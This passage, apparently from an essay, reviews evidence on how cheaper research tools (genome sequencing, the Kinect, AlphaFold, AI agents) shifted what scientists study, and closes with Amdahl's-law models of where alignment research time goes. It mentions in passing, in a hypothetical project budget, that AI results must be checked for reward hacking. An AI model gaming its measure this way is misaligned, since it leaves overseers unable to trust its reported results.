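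These studies probably understate the cost of analysis. *Micro-costing of genetic and genomic testing in oncology*, a 2026 review, found that studies of cancer testing often omit the cost of computer analysis and data management or count it as overhead. Muir and colleagues made the same complaint ten years earlier.

Even so, the totals are far below $100,000. In *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, McElwee, Sansom and colleagues (2026) found seven detailed costings of human sequencing, all of which included computer analysis and clinical interpretation. The complete cost of a genome ranged from £2,114 to £4,423 in 2024 prices.

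Analysis will take up a larger share of the cost if sequencing keeps getting cheaper and analysis doesn't. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* reports that the flow cell, the glass slide on which the machine reads the DNA, cost 62% less for Illumina's 2023 machine than for its 2017 one. If the cost of Oxford's sequencing supplies fell by that much and nothing else changed, interpretation and reporting would rise from 12% to 19% of the cost of a rare-disease case.

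The $100,000 forecast was wrong for hospitals but remains largely untested for research, because nobody seems to have worked out the cost of open-ended analysis as carefully.

### Deciding what a variant does

Clinical laboratories sort variants by the strength of the evidence that they cause disease. The Oxford laboratory followed guidelines from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, which have five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. A variant is of uncertain significance when the evidence is too thin or contradictory to decide either way. Often the variant is so rare that doctors know of almost nobody else who has it. The laboratory lists it in the report, but the doctor can do little with it.

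Cheap sequencing adds to this pile, because almost every new genome contains rare variants that nobody has studied. But laboratories can also use it to reduce the pile, which is why the Oxford team sequenced both parents of a patient. If a child has a severe disease that a single faulty copy of a gene can cause, and both parents are healthy, then a variant the child inherited from one of them is probably not to blame. Schwarze and colleagues write that sequencing the parents greatly improves the chance of finding the cause and saves analysis time. The laboratory paid for two more genomes to spare its scientists some work, which would have been far too expensive at 2005 prices.

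Variants outside genes are even harder to interpret. Inside a gene, biologists can use the genetic code, in which three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein, to tell which building block a variant changes or whether it cuts the protein short. They have nothing comparable for the rest of the genome, where most of the variants linked to common diseases lie.

One difficulty is that geneticists found these variants by looking for ones that were more common in patients. People inherit neighboring variants together, so a whole group will be more common in patients even if only one of them does any harm.

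Another is that DNA outside genes often works by turning genes up or down, and those genes may be far away. Stefan Schoenfelder of the Babraham Institute explained this to Chivers (2018), in *Studying genetics in the age of big data*. DNA is folded in the cell, so a stretch of it can touch and control a gene far away along the chromosome. Researchers who assume that it controls the nearest gene are often wrong. The folding also differs between a liver cell and an immune cell, so a variant may matter in one tissue and do nothing in another.

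Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, list how to connect thousands of known variants outside genes to the genes they act on as one of the questions of 2011 to 2019, when the cost of sequencing a genome fell toward $1,000 and below. Even height, which is easy to measure, was mostly unexplained. In 2015, researchers had candidates for a few hundred of the several thousand variants estimated to affect it, according to *Biological data sciences in genome research*.

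### Fast predictions and slow experiments

A current model can score every variant in the human genome within hours. To confirm that one of them causes a particular trait, researchers usually have to engineer cells or breed mice, which takes months to years. *Seven points on the current state of AI in genomics* (Blekhman, 2026) reports that Katie Pollard of the Gladstone Institutes made this comparison between prediction and testing at a University of Chicago symposium.

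Pollard's own group built a model called CardioAkita, which predicts how large changes in DNA alter the way it folds. They used it to quickly score new mutations in people born with heart defects. They then spent years on experiments with stem cells engineered to carry the mutations that looked most disruptive, and found both the predicted changes in folding and abnormal activity in genes that help build the heart.

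The predictions also vary in quality. The largest model Blekhman discusses, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, but he writes that this growth in scale has not brought much biological insight. He cites a 2025 test by Vishniakov and colleagues, who compared seven DNA models with copies that had the same structure but skipped the initial training on DNA. After both were trained on the task being tested, the copies often did as well or better, and the original models tended to miss variants that matter to patients. Blekhman also warns that developers usually pick the benchmarks for their own models, and that these benchmarks nearly always make the models look good.

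He suggests that faster testing might now be a better investment than improved models. In a massively parallel reporter assay, for example, researchers attach thousands of short pieces of DNA to a gene whose activity is easy to measure and see which pieces turn it up. Other methods make every possible change in a stretch of DNA, or switch off many genes at once in different cells. These methods test variants in a dish, so the results are a proxy for what happens in a patient, but they let researchers check far more of the models' predictions.

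### Consent and shared data

Large studies need to combine data from many places, but the owners often can't or won't share it. In 2015, the public archive held only about a tenth of the world's sequence data, according to *Biological data sciences in genome research*. Muir and colleagues report that about half of the archive's data was open to everyone. Access to the rest was restricted because a genome can identify the person it came from.

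The volume of data is one reason for this, but not the main one. Around 2015 an international group tried to get institutions to answer a single yes-or-no question over the internet, whether they had anyone with a given mutation. Even this was difficult, because institutions had to agree on a format, worried about privacy, and didn't like revealing unpublished data. Researchers may also have to ask participants for consent again when a new technique makes possible a kind of study the participants hadn't agreed to.

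Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand expect that studies of common disease will come to be limited mainly by whether researchers can get permission to use patients' sequence data and find a way to combine it. Hospitals will sequence millions of patients as part of ordinary care, so researchers won't need to pay for much new data.

The data also needs accurate labels. Arjun Krishnan of the University of Colorado told the Chicago symposium that about 2.5 million human transcriptomes, records of which genes are active in a sample, are already public. But laboratories label them inconsistently, and often wrongly, so it is hard to find all the samples of diseased liver, for example. Blekhman calls fixing the labels "unglamorous" and thinks much of the value will come from it.

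### From sequencing centers to everyone else

By 2003 the National Human Genome Research Institute could no longer fund its large sequencing centers with its usual one grant per project. Many of the species biologists wanted to sequence would not keep a center busy for the three to five years of a grant. So the institute paid the centers for general sequencing capacity and recruited outside scientists to advise on how to use it, based on proposals from the research community.

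This split the job in two, so a biologist with a good question could have it answered without knowing how to sequence anything. Alignment researchers who have ideas but no engineers might benefit in the same way from AI agents that run experiments.

After that, sequencing spread well beyond the institute. By 2015 more than 60 countries had sequencing machines, which together could sequence about 250,000 human genomes a year. Muir and colleagues tracked the spread across disciplines by counting the data behind papers in different journals. *Nature* and *Science* published work based on the new machines early, while *Molecular Ecology* and *Nature Chemical Biology* published little of it for years and then caught up. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand describe a sharp rise in the 2010s in the number of groups that sequenced for their own purposes. Hospitals used sequencing to diagnose cancers and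 birth defects, companies sold it to the public, and other researchers sequenced crops, microbes and ancient human remains.

By the end of the decade the institute was spending much less on sequencing, and its share of the world's output had fallen even further. But total funding from the US National Institutes of Health for projects that mentioned genome sequencing was still growing when Muir and colleagues charted it, while funding for an older technology, the microarray, declined. The money had moved from a few centers that produced data to many projects that used it.

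### Who does the work now

The staff changed too, although the evidence is scientists' recollections, not job counts. Anne Corcoran, who leads a group at the Babraham Institute, told Chivers that the doctoral students she hired in about 2003 worked entirely at the laboratory bench. By 2018 she looked first for candidates who could handle complex computer analysis. Gil McVean of Oxford said that laboratories built fifteen years earlier were 90% bench space, though nearly everyone in them now sat at a computer. He said he would reverse those proportions in a new laboratory.

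Few of the people in these interviews switched from the old work to the new. Laboratories hired physicists and statisticians, and young biologists taught themselves to program. Na Cai, who had studied biology, no longer did any experiments. Most senior scientists did not switch, and tried, not always successfully, to understand what their juniors were doing. Corcoran called it a vulnerable period, in which "the people at the top don't have the skills to check the work" of those below them. Her colleague Wolf Reik worried about this because his name goes on the papers.

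Chivers spoke mainly to people at leading British institutes, where the change was probably faster than elsewhere. Universities changed more slowly. At the University of Reading, few students took the optional computing courses, so many learned the skills at the last minute for their final projects.

One scientist, who asked not to be named, thought the new style of work was less creative. Nicole Wheeler, a data scientist at the Wellcome Sanger Institute, disagreed. She thought the creativity had moved, because researchers could now try "some crazy ideas at relatively low cost".

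### Three predictions from 2011

In *Dr. Sanger, meet Mr. Moore* (2011), the historian Stevens used a comparison with Moore's law to predict how cheap sequencing would change biology. Cheaper chips had made computers faster, but they had also changed what people used computers for and who owned one. He expected the same of sequencing.

Stevens predicted that biologists would turn to "data-greedy" questions, very general ones that only enormous amounts of data can answer. This has largely happened. The clearest examples are the programs that set out to sequence hundreds of thousands of people to study common diseases. On a smaller scale, Moritz Gerstung's team sequenced the leukemias of 1,500 patients, found about 5,000 mutations, and sorted the patients into 11 groups to help doctors decide who should risk a bone-marrow transplant. Stevens did not attribute the shift entirely to the sequencing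 machines, because biology was already moving this way. Cheap sequencing also helped some studies that need little data, such as the search for the causes of single-gene diseases.

He also predicted that biologists would use the machines for much more than reading genomes. He was right, and this had already begun when he wrote. A sequencer reads and counts fragments of DNA, so it can measure any property of a cell that biologists can turn into such fragments. To find out which genes are active, for instance, researchers copy a cell's RNA, which carries instructions from active genes, into DNA and count the copies. To find out how a chromosome folds, they join pieces of DNA that lie close together and read the joined pieces. Schoenfelder, who works on folding, said in 2018 that the field was only about 15 years old. Stevens went further and suggested that these uses might eventually displace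 the genome from the center of biology. That is harder to judge, because most of these methods still use a reference genome to make sense of the fragments.

His prediction about small laboratories was less accurate. He pointed to a $50,000 benchtop machine and thought work might shift back from big collaborations to individual investigators, with less direction from above and less data sharing. Small laboratories did get access to sequencing, but the cheapest genomes come from large facilities, because the machines are expensive and have to be kept in use. Oxford's cost £474,373, plus £55,641 a year for maintenance. Schwarze and colleagues calculated that a rare-disease case would cost £10,805 at a laboratory handling 100 samples a year and £6,046 at one handling 2,000, even without bulk discounts. The "$1,000 genome" of 2015 came from an Illumina system that could sequence 18,000 people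 a year.

Control over which questions to study therefore spread much more widely than the sequencers did. An investigator today can order data from a large facility without owning a sequencer, which is closer to the institute's 2003 arrangement than to the way people own personal computers. Stevens's guess about sharing looks better, given how little of the world's data reached the public archive, though the size of the data and privacy law explain more of that than the independence of small laboratories does.

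### Did borrowed tools narrow the questions?

Five years later, Stevens (2016) was more critical, arguing in *Hadooping the Genome* that geneticists coped with the flood of data by borrowing software that engineers had written for searching text, and that the software then influenced which problems they chose.

Geneticists had been borrowing methods from computing for decades. In 1953 Hans Peter Luhn of IBM devised a way to search a long list quickly by sorting its items into "buckets". In the 1990s geneticists used descendants of his method to find where fragments of a genome overlap. In 2000 the company Celera, which was racing the public Human Genome Project, agreed to pay $283 million for a firm that built text-searching computers and whose main customers included the US National Security Agency. Programmers needed a faster method for the short fragments from next-generation machines,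 and they adapted a 1994 method for compressing files. It rearranges a text so that identical letters tend to end up side by side, and the rearranged text also works as a compact index to the original. From 2009 some laboratories used Hadoop, a free imitation of the system that Google had built to process web pages.

All these tools are good at finding and counting strings of letters. Stevens thinks this is why so much of genomics looks for strings that are more common in sick people than in healthy ones. When the early studies of this kind failed to explain most inherited disease, many researchers ran the same sort of search on more data. He worries that this crowds out work that doesn't use large datasets, such as close study of single cases. He also thinks that producing more data creates a need for faster searching, which in turn justifies producing more data.

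Stevens bases this on published descriptions of the algorithms. He doesn't count how many projects geneticists chose or dropped because of their software, so he can't show how strong the effect was. Research on folding weakens the strong version of his argument, since it relies on the same tools to study a property that no text has. The early neglect of structural variation, which these tools tend to miss when the fragments are short, does support a weaker version.

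Some people who build DNA models have since reached a similar view. Alex Lu of Microsoft Research told the Chicago symposium that models built for human language are poorly suited to DNA, because DNA is highly repetitive, has no obvious words or sentences, and has working parts that are few and far apart. He had earlier trained a much smaller model using the biological principle that evolution tends to preserve the sequences that matter. It picked out meaningful features in a class of proteins that larger models had handled poorly.

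## Measured effects of cheaper research tools on what scientists study

Stevens argued that borrowed software narrowed what geneticists studied, but he didn't count their projects. Economists and other researchers have made such counts for several tools. They look at what thousands of scientists published before and after a tool arrived, and usually compare those scientists or their subjects with others that the tool affected less.

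### The Kinect

In November 2010 Microsoft began selling the Kinect, a $150 Xbox accessory that let people control games by moving their bodies. A week later Héctor Martín, a Spanish student, released free software that let an ordinary computer read the Kinect's data.

Before the Kinect, computer scientists who worked on motion sensing wrote their own programs to work out depth and movement from camera images. A program written for one setting rarely worked in another. Cameras that measured depth directly cost $10,000 to $20,000, and their images still needed a lot of cleaning up. The Kinect tracked depth and movement well enough indoors that a beginner could use the results. The field had no warning that a skill some researchers had spent years acquiring would become widely available within days.

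The case is useful because the Kinect arrived without warning. When a tool arrives in a field that is already booming, it is hard to tell whether the tool or the boom changed what people studied. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, compared papers from 2007–2010 with papers from 2011–2014 in a large database of engineering and computer science. They followed 12,549 specialists, who had published on motion sensing before the Kinect, and 9,590 newcomers, who first did so afterward. They matched both groups with other researchers who had similar publication records before the launch. To measure the range of each person's work, they used a program that sorted each year's abstracts into about 50 topics based on which words occurred together.

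| Change compared with matched researchers | Specialists | Newcomers | Newcomers, without their motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics per year | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| Shift in topics from one year to the next | +7% | +66% | +22% |

The specialists published more after they lost their advantage. Their average output rose from 1.18 to 1.25 papers a year, while that of the matched researchers fell from 1.21 to 1.15. They also branched out slightly, as the 5% increase is about a sixth of an extra topic a year. Those who had concentrated most on motion sensing branched out the most. One specialist adapted computer vision methods to diagnose malaria and identify tumors, and another moved on to virtual reality. A researcher told Furman and Teodoridis that the field's topics had shifted from how to capture shape and motion to what to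 do with the information.

Newcomers changed much more. One had worked on sound waves and went on to detect seizures in infants from audio and video.

The figures for newcomers are probably too high. To count as a newcomer, a researcher had to publish on a subject that was new to them after 2010, but the matched researchers did not have to. People who take up a new subject may have been about to expand their work anyway. Leaving out the motion-sensing papers, as in the last column, only partly solves this. The specialists' figures don't have this problem, because Furman and Teodoridis chose the specialists by what they had done before the launch. Their main sample leaves out anyone who stopped publishing, so it could miss specialists who gave up, but they report that the results hold when they include everyone.

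The Kinect saved money as well as labor. Furman and Teodoridis think the lower price made little difference to laboratories that already specialized in computer vision, but they accept that it may have encouraged newcomers to experiment.

### Why biologists keep studying the same genes

By 2014, cheap sequencing had not spread biologists' attention to all human genes. Nearly all the genes that code for proteins had been identified by 2003, and sequencing an obscure gene costs no more than sequencing a famous one. Yet *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, published in 2014, reports that more than a third of protein-coding genes still had almost no literature. The study calls these genes the "ignorome" and examines whether biologists neglect them out of habit, by following each other, or because the genes themselves are unusual.

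In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) accurately predicted how many papers biologists had published on each human gene. They used a few of the gene's chemical, physical and biological properties, together with what was known about its counterparts in laboratory organisms. The same information predicted when the first paper on a gene appeared, how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on it, and whether anyone had developed drugs against it.

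The result fits the simple explanation that biologists started with the genes their older methods could reach, and later researchers built on what they found. Cheap sequencing came too late to affect those first choices. However, predicting the neglect accurately doesn't show what caused it.

Habit also influences which genes scientists study. Many modern experiments measure thousands of genes at once and produce a list of "hits", the genes that seem to be involved in whatever the experiment is about. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, a 2024 follow-up, reports that neglected genes are often hits, but that scientists drop them when they summarize and write up their results. Later papers then keep the same focus on familiar genes.

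The COVID-19 pandemic provided a fresh test because the virus was new. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* looked at human genes that genome-wide experiments had linked to the disease. Of these, the early COVID-19 literature covered only those that biologists had already studied more than other genes. The 2020 paper includes the caveats that follow-up work might still appear and that the importance of the ignored genes was not yet clear.

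It makes sense for scientists to favor familiar genes. Someone with a hundred hits can explain a familiar gene by citing earlier papers, but might need years of laboratory work to say anything about an unfamiliar one. Sequencing made genes cheaper to find but did not shorten that laboratory work.

In Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's account, geneticists took up new questions at every price of sequencing. Many of those questions were about whole genomes, such as how mutation rates vary between tumors, and researchers could answer them without spending years on an obscure gene. Taken with these counts, this history shows that a field can change its questions a great deal while its attention to particular genes barely changes.

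### What structural biologists did after AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into affects what it does. Thanks to cheap sequencing, biologists know the amino acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins. Finding a shape by experiment takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more, so biologists had experimental structures for less than 0.1% of these proteins. AlphaFold2, an AI system built by Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence. In July 2021 the company put 365,000 predicted structures online for free, and a year later it had released more than 200 million.

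The number of new experimental protein structures hardly changed after AlphaFold's release, although structural biologists, whose main job had been to find these structures, might have been expected to move to other work. Hill and Stein (2026) report this in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, using the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where researchers must deposit their structures if they want to publish. By early 2024, more than 60% of new deposits used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. They also didn't clearly shift toward the proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, although Hill and Stein mention a study by Qian that found such a shift within narrow classes of protein.

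Hill and Stein offer two explanations. Structural biologists may prefer the work they trained for, and many have tenure. Structural biologists themselves favor the other explanation, that the predictions can't replace experiments. AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, but researchers may want to know its shape when a drug is attached. In a comparison of about 100 structures, roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed most confidently were in the wrong position.

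AlphaFold did change how researchers determine protein structures. Most structures come from firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, which gives a pattern that researchers must convert into a shape. The conversion is easier if they start from the known shape of a similar protein. This shortcut used to be difficult for proteins with no known relative, and researchers managed it in just under half of cases. After AlphaFold, the share rose by 21 percentage points because a predicted structure can serve as the starting shape. By early 2024, researchers using the shortcut on a protein without a close known relative started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

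AlphaFold came closest to replacing the smaller group of laboratories that had already been predicting structures by computer. Hill and Stein cite a study by Cavalli, who found that after AlphaFold's first version appeared in 2018, these laboratories hired more computer scientists if a life scientist ran them.

#### More new proteins, or more about the old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether experimenters used AlphaFold to explore. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. They estimate that deposits of experimental structures rose by 41% for a protein that AlphaFold covers completely. Nearly all the growth was in proteins that already had a structure, for which deposits rose by 64%. First structures did not increase, and those that appeared tended to be of proteins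 closely related to solved ones. Researchers deposited more structures of proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, and fewer from unexplored families.

Mohnen and Gans argue that future AI systems will learn from today's experiments, and that a structure from an unexplored family would be especially useful to them. But the laboratory that does the difficult experiment doesn't receive most of that benefit, so it has no reason to consider what future systems would lose if the experiment weren't done.

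*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) used the same archive and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. The share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently. Papers that cite AlphaFold also covered 38% more novel proteins than papers that don't.

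The two studies conflict partly because they count differently. Mohnen and Gans count structures, so a team that solves one protein with twenty different drugs attached adds twenty to the total. Sun and colleagues count everything a team deposits on one day as a single project. They also compare the years after 2021 with a declining trend, while Mohnen and Gans compare different proteins over the same years. First structures could therefore stop decreasing in Sun and colleagues' comparison without increasing in Mohnen and Gans's.

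That doesn't explain why one team finds experimenters staying near known proteins and the other finds them moving away, and the question is still open. Both designs have weak points. Researchers with unusual proteins have the most reason to use AlphaFold and cite it, so citations aren't evidence that AlphaFold led them to those proteins. AlphaFold's confidence depends partly on how much biologists already knew about a protein and its relatives, which could also affect how much they study it. Mohnen and Gans adjust for this, but only for what they can measure.

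#### The people who use the structures

Findings are more consistent for biologists who use protein structures but don't determine them. Hill and Stein followed papers on 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers about structure determination. About 8% of the proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Research on the rest grew by 16 to 25% relative to research on that 8%, and by 35 to 40% in the final year. Sun and colleagues, using a different collection of papers, also found more work on genes without experimental structures. Attention to neglected human genes had been declining for years, and they estimate that it was 29% higher than it would otherwise have been.

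For example, Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that was essential for sperm and egg to fuse, but couldn't work out how it recognized sperm. An AlphaFold prediction suggested that three other proteins, one of which had no known role in reproduction, formed a group that did the recognizing, and experiments then supported the idea. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight*, some such proteins were impractical to study by experiment, and there may have been too few structural biologists to study them all, so biologists hadn't necessarily neglected them for lack of interest.

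AlphaFold may not deserve all the credit for the increase. By 2024 only about 2% of protein papers cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers. The rate was 50% higher for papers on unsolved proteins, which Hill and Stein take as evidence that AlphaFold was the main cause. But a gap of about one percentage point is much smaller than the growth they want to explain. Either most people who used the predictions didn't cite the AlphaFold papers, as Hill and Stein suggest may be the case, or something else also drew biologists to these proteins. The growth also started from a low base, since solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each.

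In early drug research, Hill and Stein found no shift toward proteins with newly predicted structures, though their data are noisy and omit what companies keep private. A government program estimates that as many as 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. Researchers need good evidence that a protein is involved in a disease before they test drugs on it, and the protein's structure alone doesn't provide that evidence.

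The specialists mostly kept their jobs and changed their methods, while people who had never solved a structure changed direction more. This resembles what happened after the Kinect came out. If alignment follows the same pattern, researchers who have ideas but no engineers will change direction most.

### Do scientists who use AI cover less ground?

The most widely discussed evidence that AI narrows science comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They used a language model to search the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, from 1980 to 2025, and classified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI methods. Their definition of AI is broad, and the most common methods include principal component analysis, a statistical technique much older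 than chatbots.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Their teams were smaller, mainly because they included fewer junior scientists. An average team had 1.99 junior scientists instead of 2.89, or 31% fewer, and 11% fewer established scientists.

To measure range, Hao and colleagues used another language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared the areas covered by random batches of AI papers and other papers. The AI batches covered 4.63% less area, and the gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which Hao and colleagues take as a sign that many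 people are working on the same thing without building on each other's results.

Hao and colleagues also looked for reasons why AI use was so concentrated. Scientists used AI where they had plenty of data, while a topic's funding and existing impact made almost no difference. They worry that questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are scarce, will be neglected.

The 4.63% is the difference between two groups of papers. It doesn't show that science as a whole covers less ground than it would without AI, because nobody observed whether the scientists who wrote the AI papers would otherwise have chosen more varied topics. The measurement is also a problem, because Hao and colleagues identified AI papers by their vocabulary, and papers that share vocabulary tend to lie close together in a space built from text, even if their subjects are quite different. One of their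 results is in the opposite direction, since papers that cite an AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than those that cite a non-AI paper. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found a similar concentration using a different method. It analyzed 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 across all the main branches of scholarship. A language model extracted the sentences about methods from each abstract, then classified the work as using AI or only mentioning it. Work that used AI was concentrated in fewer topics. It also attracted more citations and, outside some of the physical sciences and engineering, more retractions.

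*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it links AI use to greater novelty, both in what researchers study and in how they combine ideas. The benefits are high when researchers adapt AI to their own field instead of just importing it. But individual papers can be novel while researchers crowd into the same areas. For example, a hundred teams could each predict something new from the same large dataset.

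In *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, Farrell argues that career incentives push scientists toward similar work. When one kind of paper gets past reviewers, others copy it, and it becomes what he calls a genre. His example from political science is the survey experiment, in which researchers vary the wording of a question and compare the answers. Such studies are easy to publish but, in his view, often teach readers little about politics. He expects language models to speed up this copying because they are good at reproducing genres. Farrell has not measured this effect, but his theory would explain why scientists might crowd together even when the tool could do something else.

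### When a cheap tool broadens a field

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because one researcher's range is different from a field's. Furman and Teodoridis measured how many topics each researcher covered, while Hao and colleagues measured the spread of whole groups of papers. Both findings could be true of the same tool. If a hundred researchers all add the same new topic, each of them becomes broader, but the field gains at most one topic and may become more crowded.

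Sun and colleagues propose that a whole field will shift toward the projects where a tool most improves the chance of success, measured as the chance with the tool divided by the chance without it. Suppose a tool raises the chance of success from 50% to 55% for a familiar protein and from 5% to 15% for an unfamiliar one. The ratios are 1.1 and 3. Researchers can only do so many projects, so some will give up a familiar protein for an unfamiliar one. If the ratio is higher for familiar proteins, they will move the other way.

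Their example of a tool that favors familiar subjects is the older shortcut in X-ray studies of proteins, which starts from the known structure of a similar protein. It helps a great deal when a close relative's structure has been solved and very little otherwise. AlphaFold then supplied starting structures for proteins without solved relatives, so the same shortcut became useful for studying unfamiliar proteins.

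The rule also explains why some genes stayed neglected after sequencing became cheap. Sequencing a gene does little to improve the chance of finding out what it does, so the ratio is close to 1 for both well-known and obscure genes, and researchers had no new reason to switch from the genes they already studied.

AI agents currently improve the odds of success most on alignment problems where progress can already be scored. If Sun and colleagues are right, researchers will shift toward those problems unless agents also make it much easier to devise measures for the others. Letting agents choose the topics may not broaden the research, because Tang and Yang (2026) found in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* that agents' ideas were more concentrated than those in human papers.

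More capable agents could reverse the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes two economic models by Gans in which AI fills in the gaps between things scientists already know. While the AI is weak or moderately good at this, it mainly makes work in well-understood areas cheaper, so scientists do more of it. Once the AI is good enough, they turn to more novel research. Hao and colleagues' data come mostly from tools far weaker than today's agents, so they may not be a good guide to what happens next.

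## Why effort moves to the steps that stay slow

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the main limits on progress. If every project still needs people for those tasks, both follow from automating the rest. Economists disagree about how long projects will need people for them, and about whether cheap experiments can partly replace the slow steps.

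### A project of 1,000 hours

Computer engineers call the arithmetic Amdahl's law. Suppose part of a job gets faster and the rest doesn't. If p is the share of the time that the faster part used to take, and s is how many times faster it becomes, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

A hypothetical alignment project takes a team 1,000 hours. The team spends 600 of them on routine work, 150 choosing the question and the measure, 150 checking the results for errors and reward hacking, and 100 deciding what the results mean and writing them up. If agents make the routine work twenty times faster, it takes 30 hours of the team's time.

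| Step | Hours before | Share | Hours after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 600 | 60% | 30 | 7% |
| Choosing question and measure | 150 | 15% | 150 | 35% |
| Checking | 150 | 15% | 150 | 35% |
| Deciding and writing | 100 | 10% | 100 | 23% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 430 | |

The team now works 2.3 times as fast overall, although routine work is twenty times as fast. Checking takes as many hours as before, but its share of the team's time has risen from 15% to 35%. Better agents would add little speed. Even if routine work took no time, the other steps would still take 400 hours, so the team could never work more than 2.5 times as fast as it did before the agents.

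The team also has a new reason to work on its slow steps. Before the team used agents, a tool that halved checking time would have shortened the project by 7.5%. Now it would shorten the project by 17% and save more hours than eliminating the remaining routine work would.

Those steps take 400 hours today, but they may be possible to do in less. Geneticists in 2010 expected interpretation to stay slow and expensive, but hospital laboratories later made much of it routine.

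### Five projects instead of one

A team that finishes early will probably take on more work. Five unrelated projects would need 2,150 hours, of which only 150 would be routine. A team with 1,000 hours couldn't do that, but it might try five versions of one project, with one question, one measure and one write-up. Choosing, deciding and writing would take 250 hours in total, the same as for one project.

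Checking doesn't shrink in this way, because each method may exploit a different flaw in the measure. Checking five results takes 750 hours, which brings the total to 1,150. The team has only 600 hours left for checking, enough for four results. Even if the agents did all the routine work without help, five versions would take the full 1,000 hours, leaving no time for a sixth.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same problem at the company. Once its engineers produced much more code, human review became a bottleneck. The company now has an AI reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. It also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

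A team can also deal with the shortage by checking less. It could spend 120 hours on each result instead of 150, or publish the fifth without checking it. Amdahl's law shows which step will be short of time, but not whether anyone will give it more. A timesheet from a team that did this would show less checking than the project needed, but the published results might look fine.

### When one step can replace another

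Amdahl's law applies when a project needs its steps in fixed proportions. But when one step becomes cheaper, people may use more of it and less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If one step becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains the extremes with shoes and butter. Left and right shoes are what economists call complements. A left shoe is useless without a right one, so people won't buy more left shoes just because those get cheaper. Butter and margarine are substitutes. Each can replace the other, so if margarine becomes much cheaper, people may buy it almost exclusively.

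With p and s as before, the share of time that people spend on the cheaper step is

p × s^(σ − 1) / (p × s^(σ − 1) + 1 − p)

The overall gain is the lower half of this fraction raised to the power 1 / (σ − 1), or s^p if σ is exactly 1. For the 1,000-hour project, where p is 0.6 and s is 20, this gives:

| σ | Share of time on routine work | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 7% | 2.3 times |
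| 0.5 | 25% | 3.5 times |
| 1 | 60% | 6.0 times |
| 2 | 97% | 12.4 times |

When the elasticity of substitution between steps is below 1, more of one step can't easily make up for less of another, and people spend a smaller share of their time on the step that got faster. At 1, the team does enough extra routine work to keep that share the same. Above 1, the prediction reverses, and people spend most of their time on the step that got faster.

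Kwa used this model to estimate how much AI had helped researchers at Anthropic, where code output per person per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. Their research output would then have risen about 2.8-fold, and the estimate changes little for any σ between 0.5 and 2.

If research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most have doubled. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that coding can partly replace other work, unless much of the new code is of little use. AI may write more lines for the same job, and researchers may ask for programs they don't need. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

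The model also holds only if people divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, and they may not. Kwa suggests that some researchers write more code because doing it with AI is fun, and mentions an earlier METR experiment in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. Structural biologists mostly kept determining structures after AlphaFold, perhaps partly because they liked the work.

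In alignment, σ probably differs a lot between pairs of steps. A team that can try a hundred training methods overnight doesn't need to think hard about which ones to try. But if nobody knows whether a test measures honesty or only politeness, running it a hundred more times won't settle the question.

### Cheap research can mean more research

Lower prices also affect how much research people want. If the price of something halves and people buy more than twice as much, they spend more on it in total. In genomics, US public funding for projects that mentioned sequencing was still growing long after the price had collapsed.

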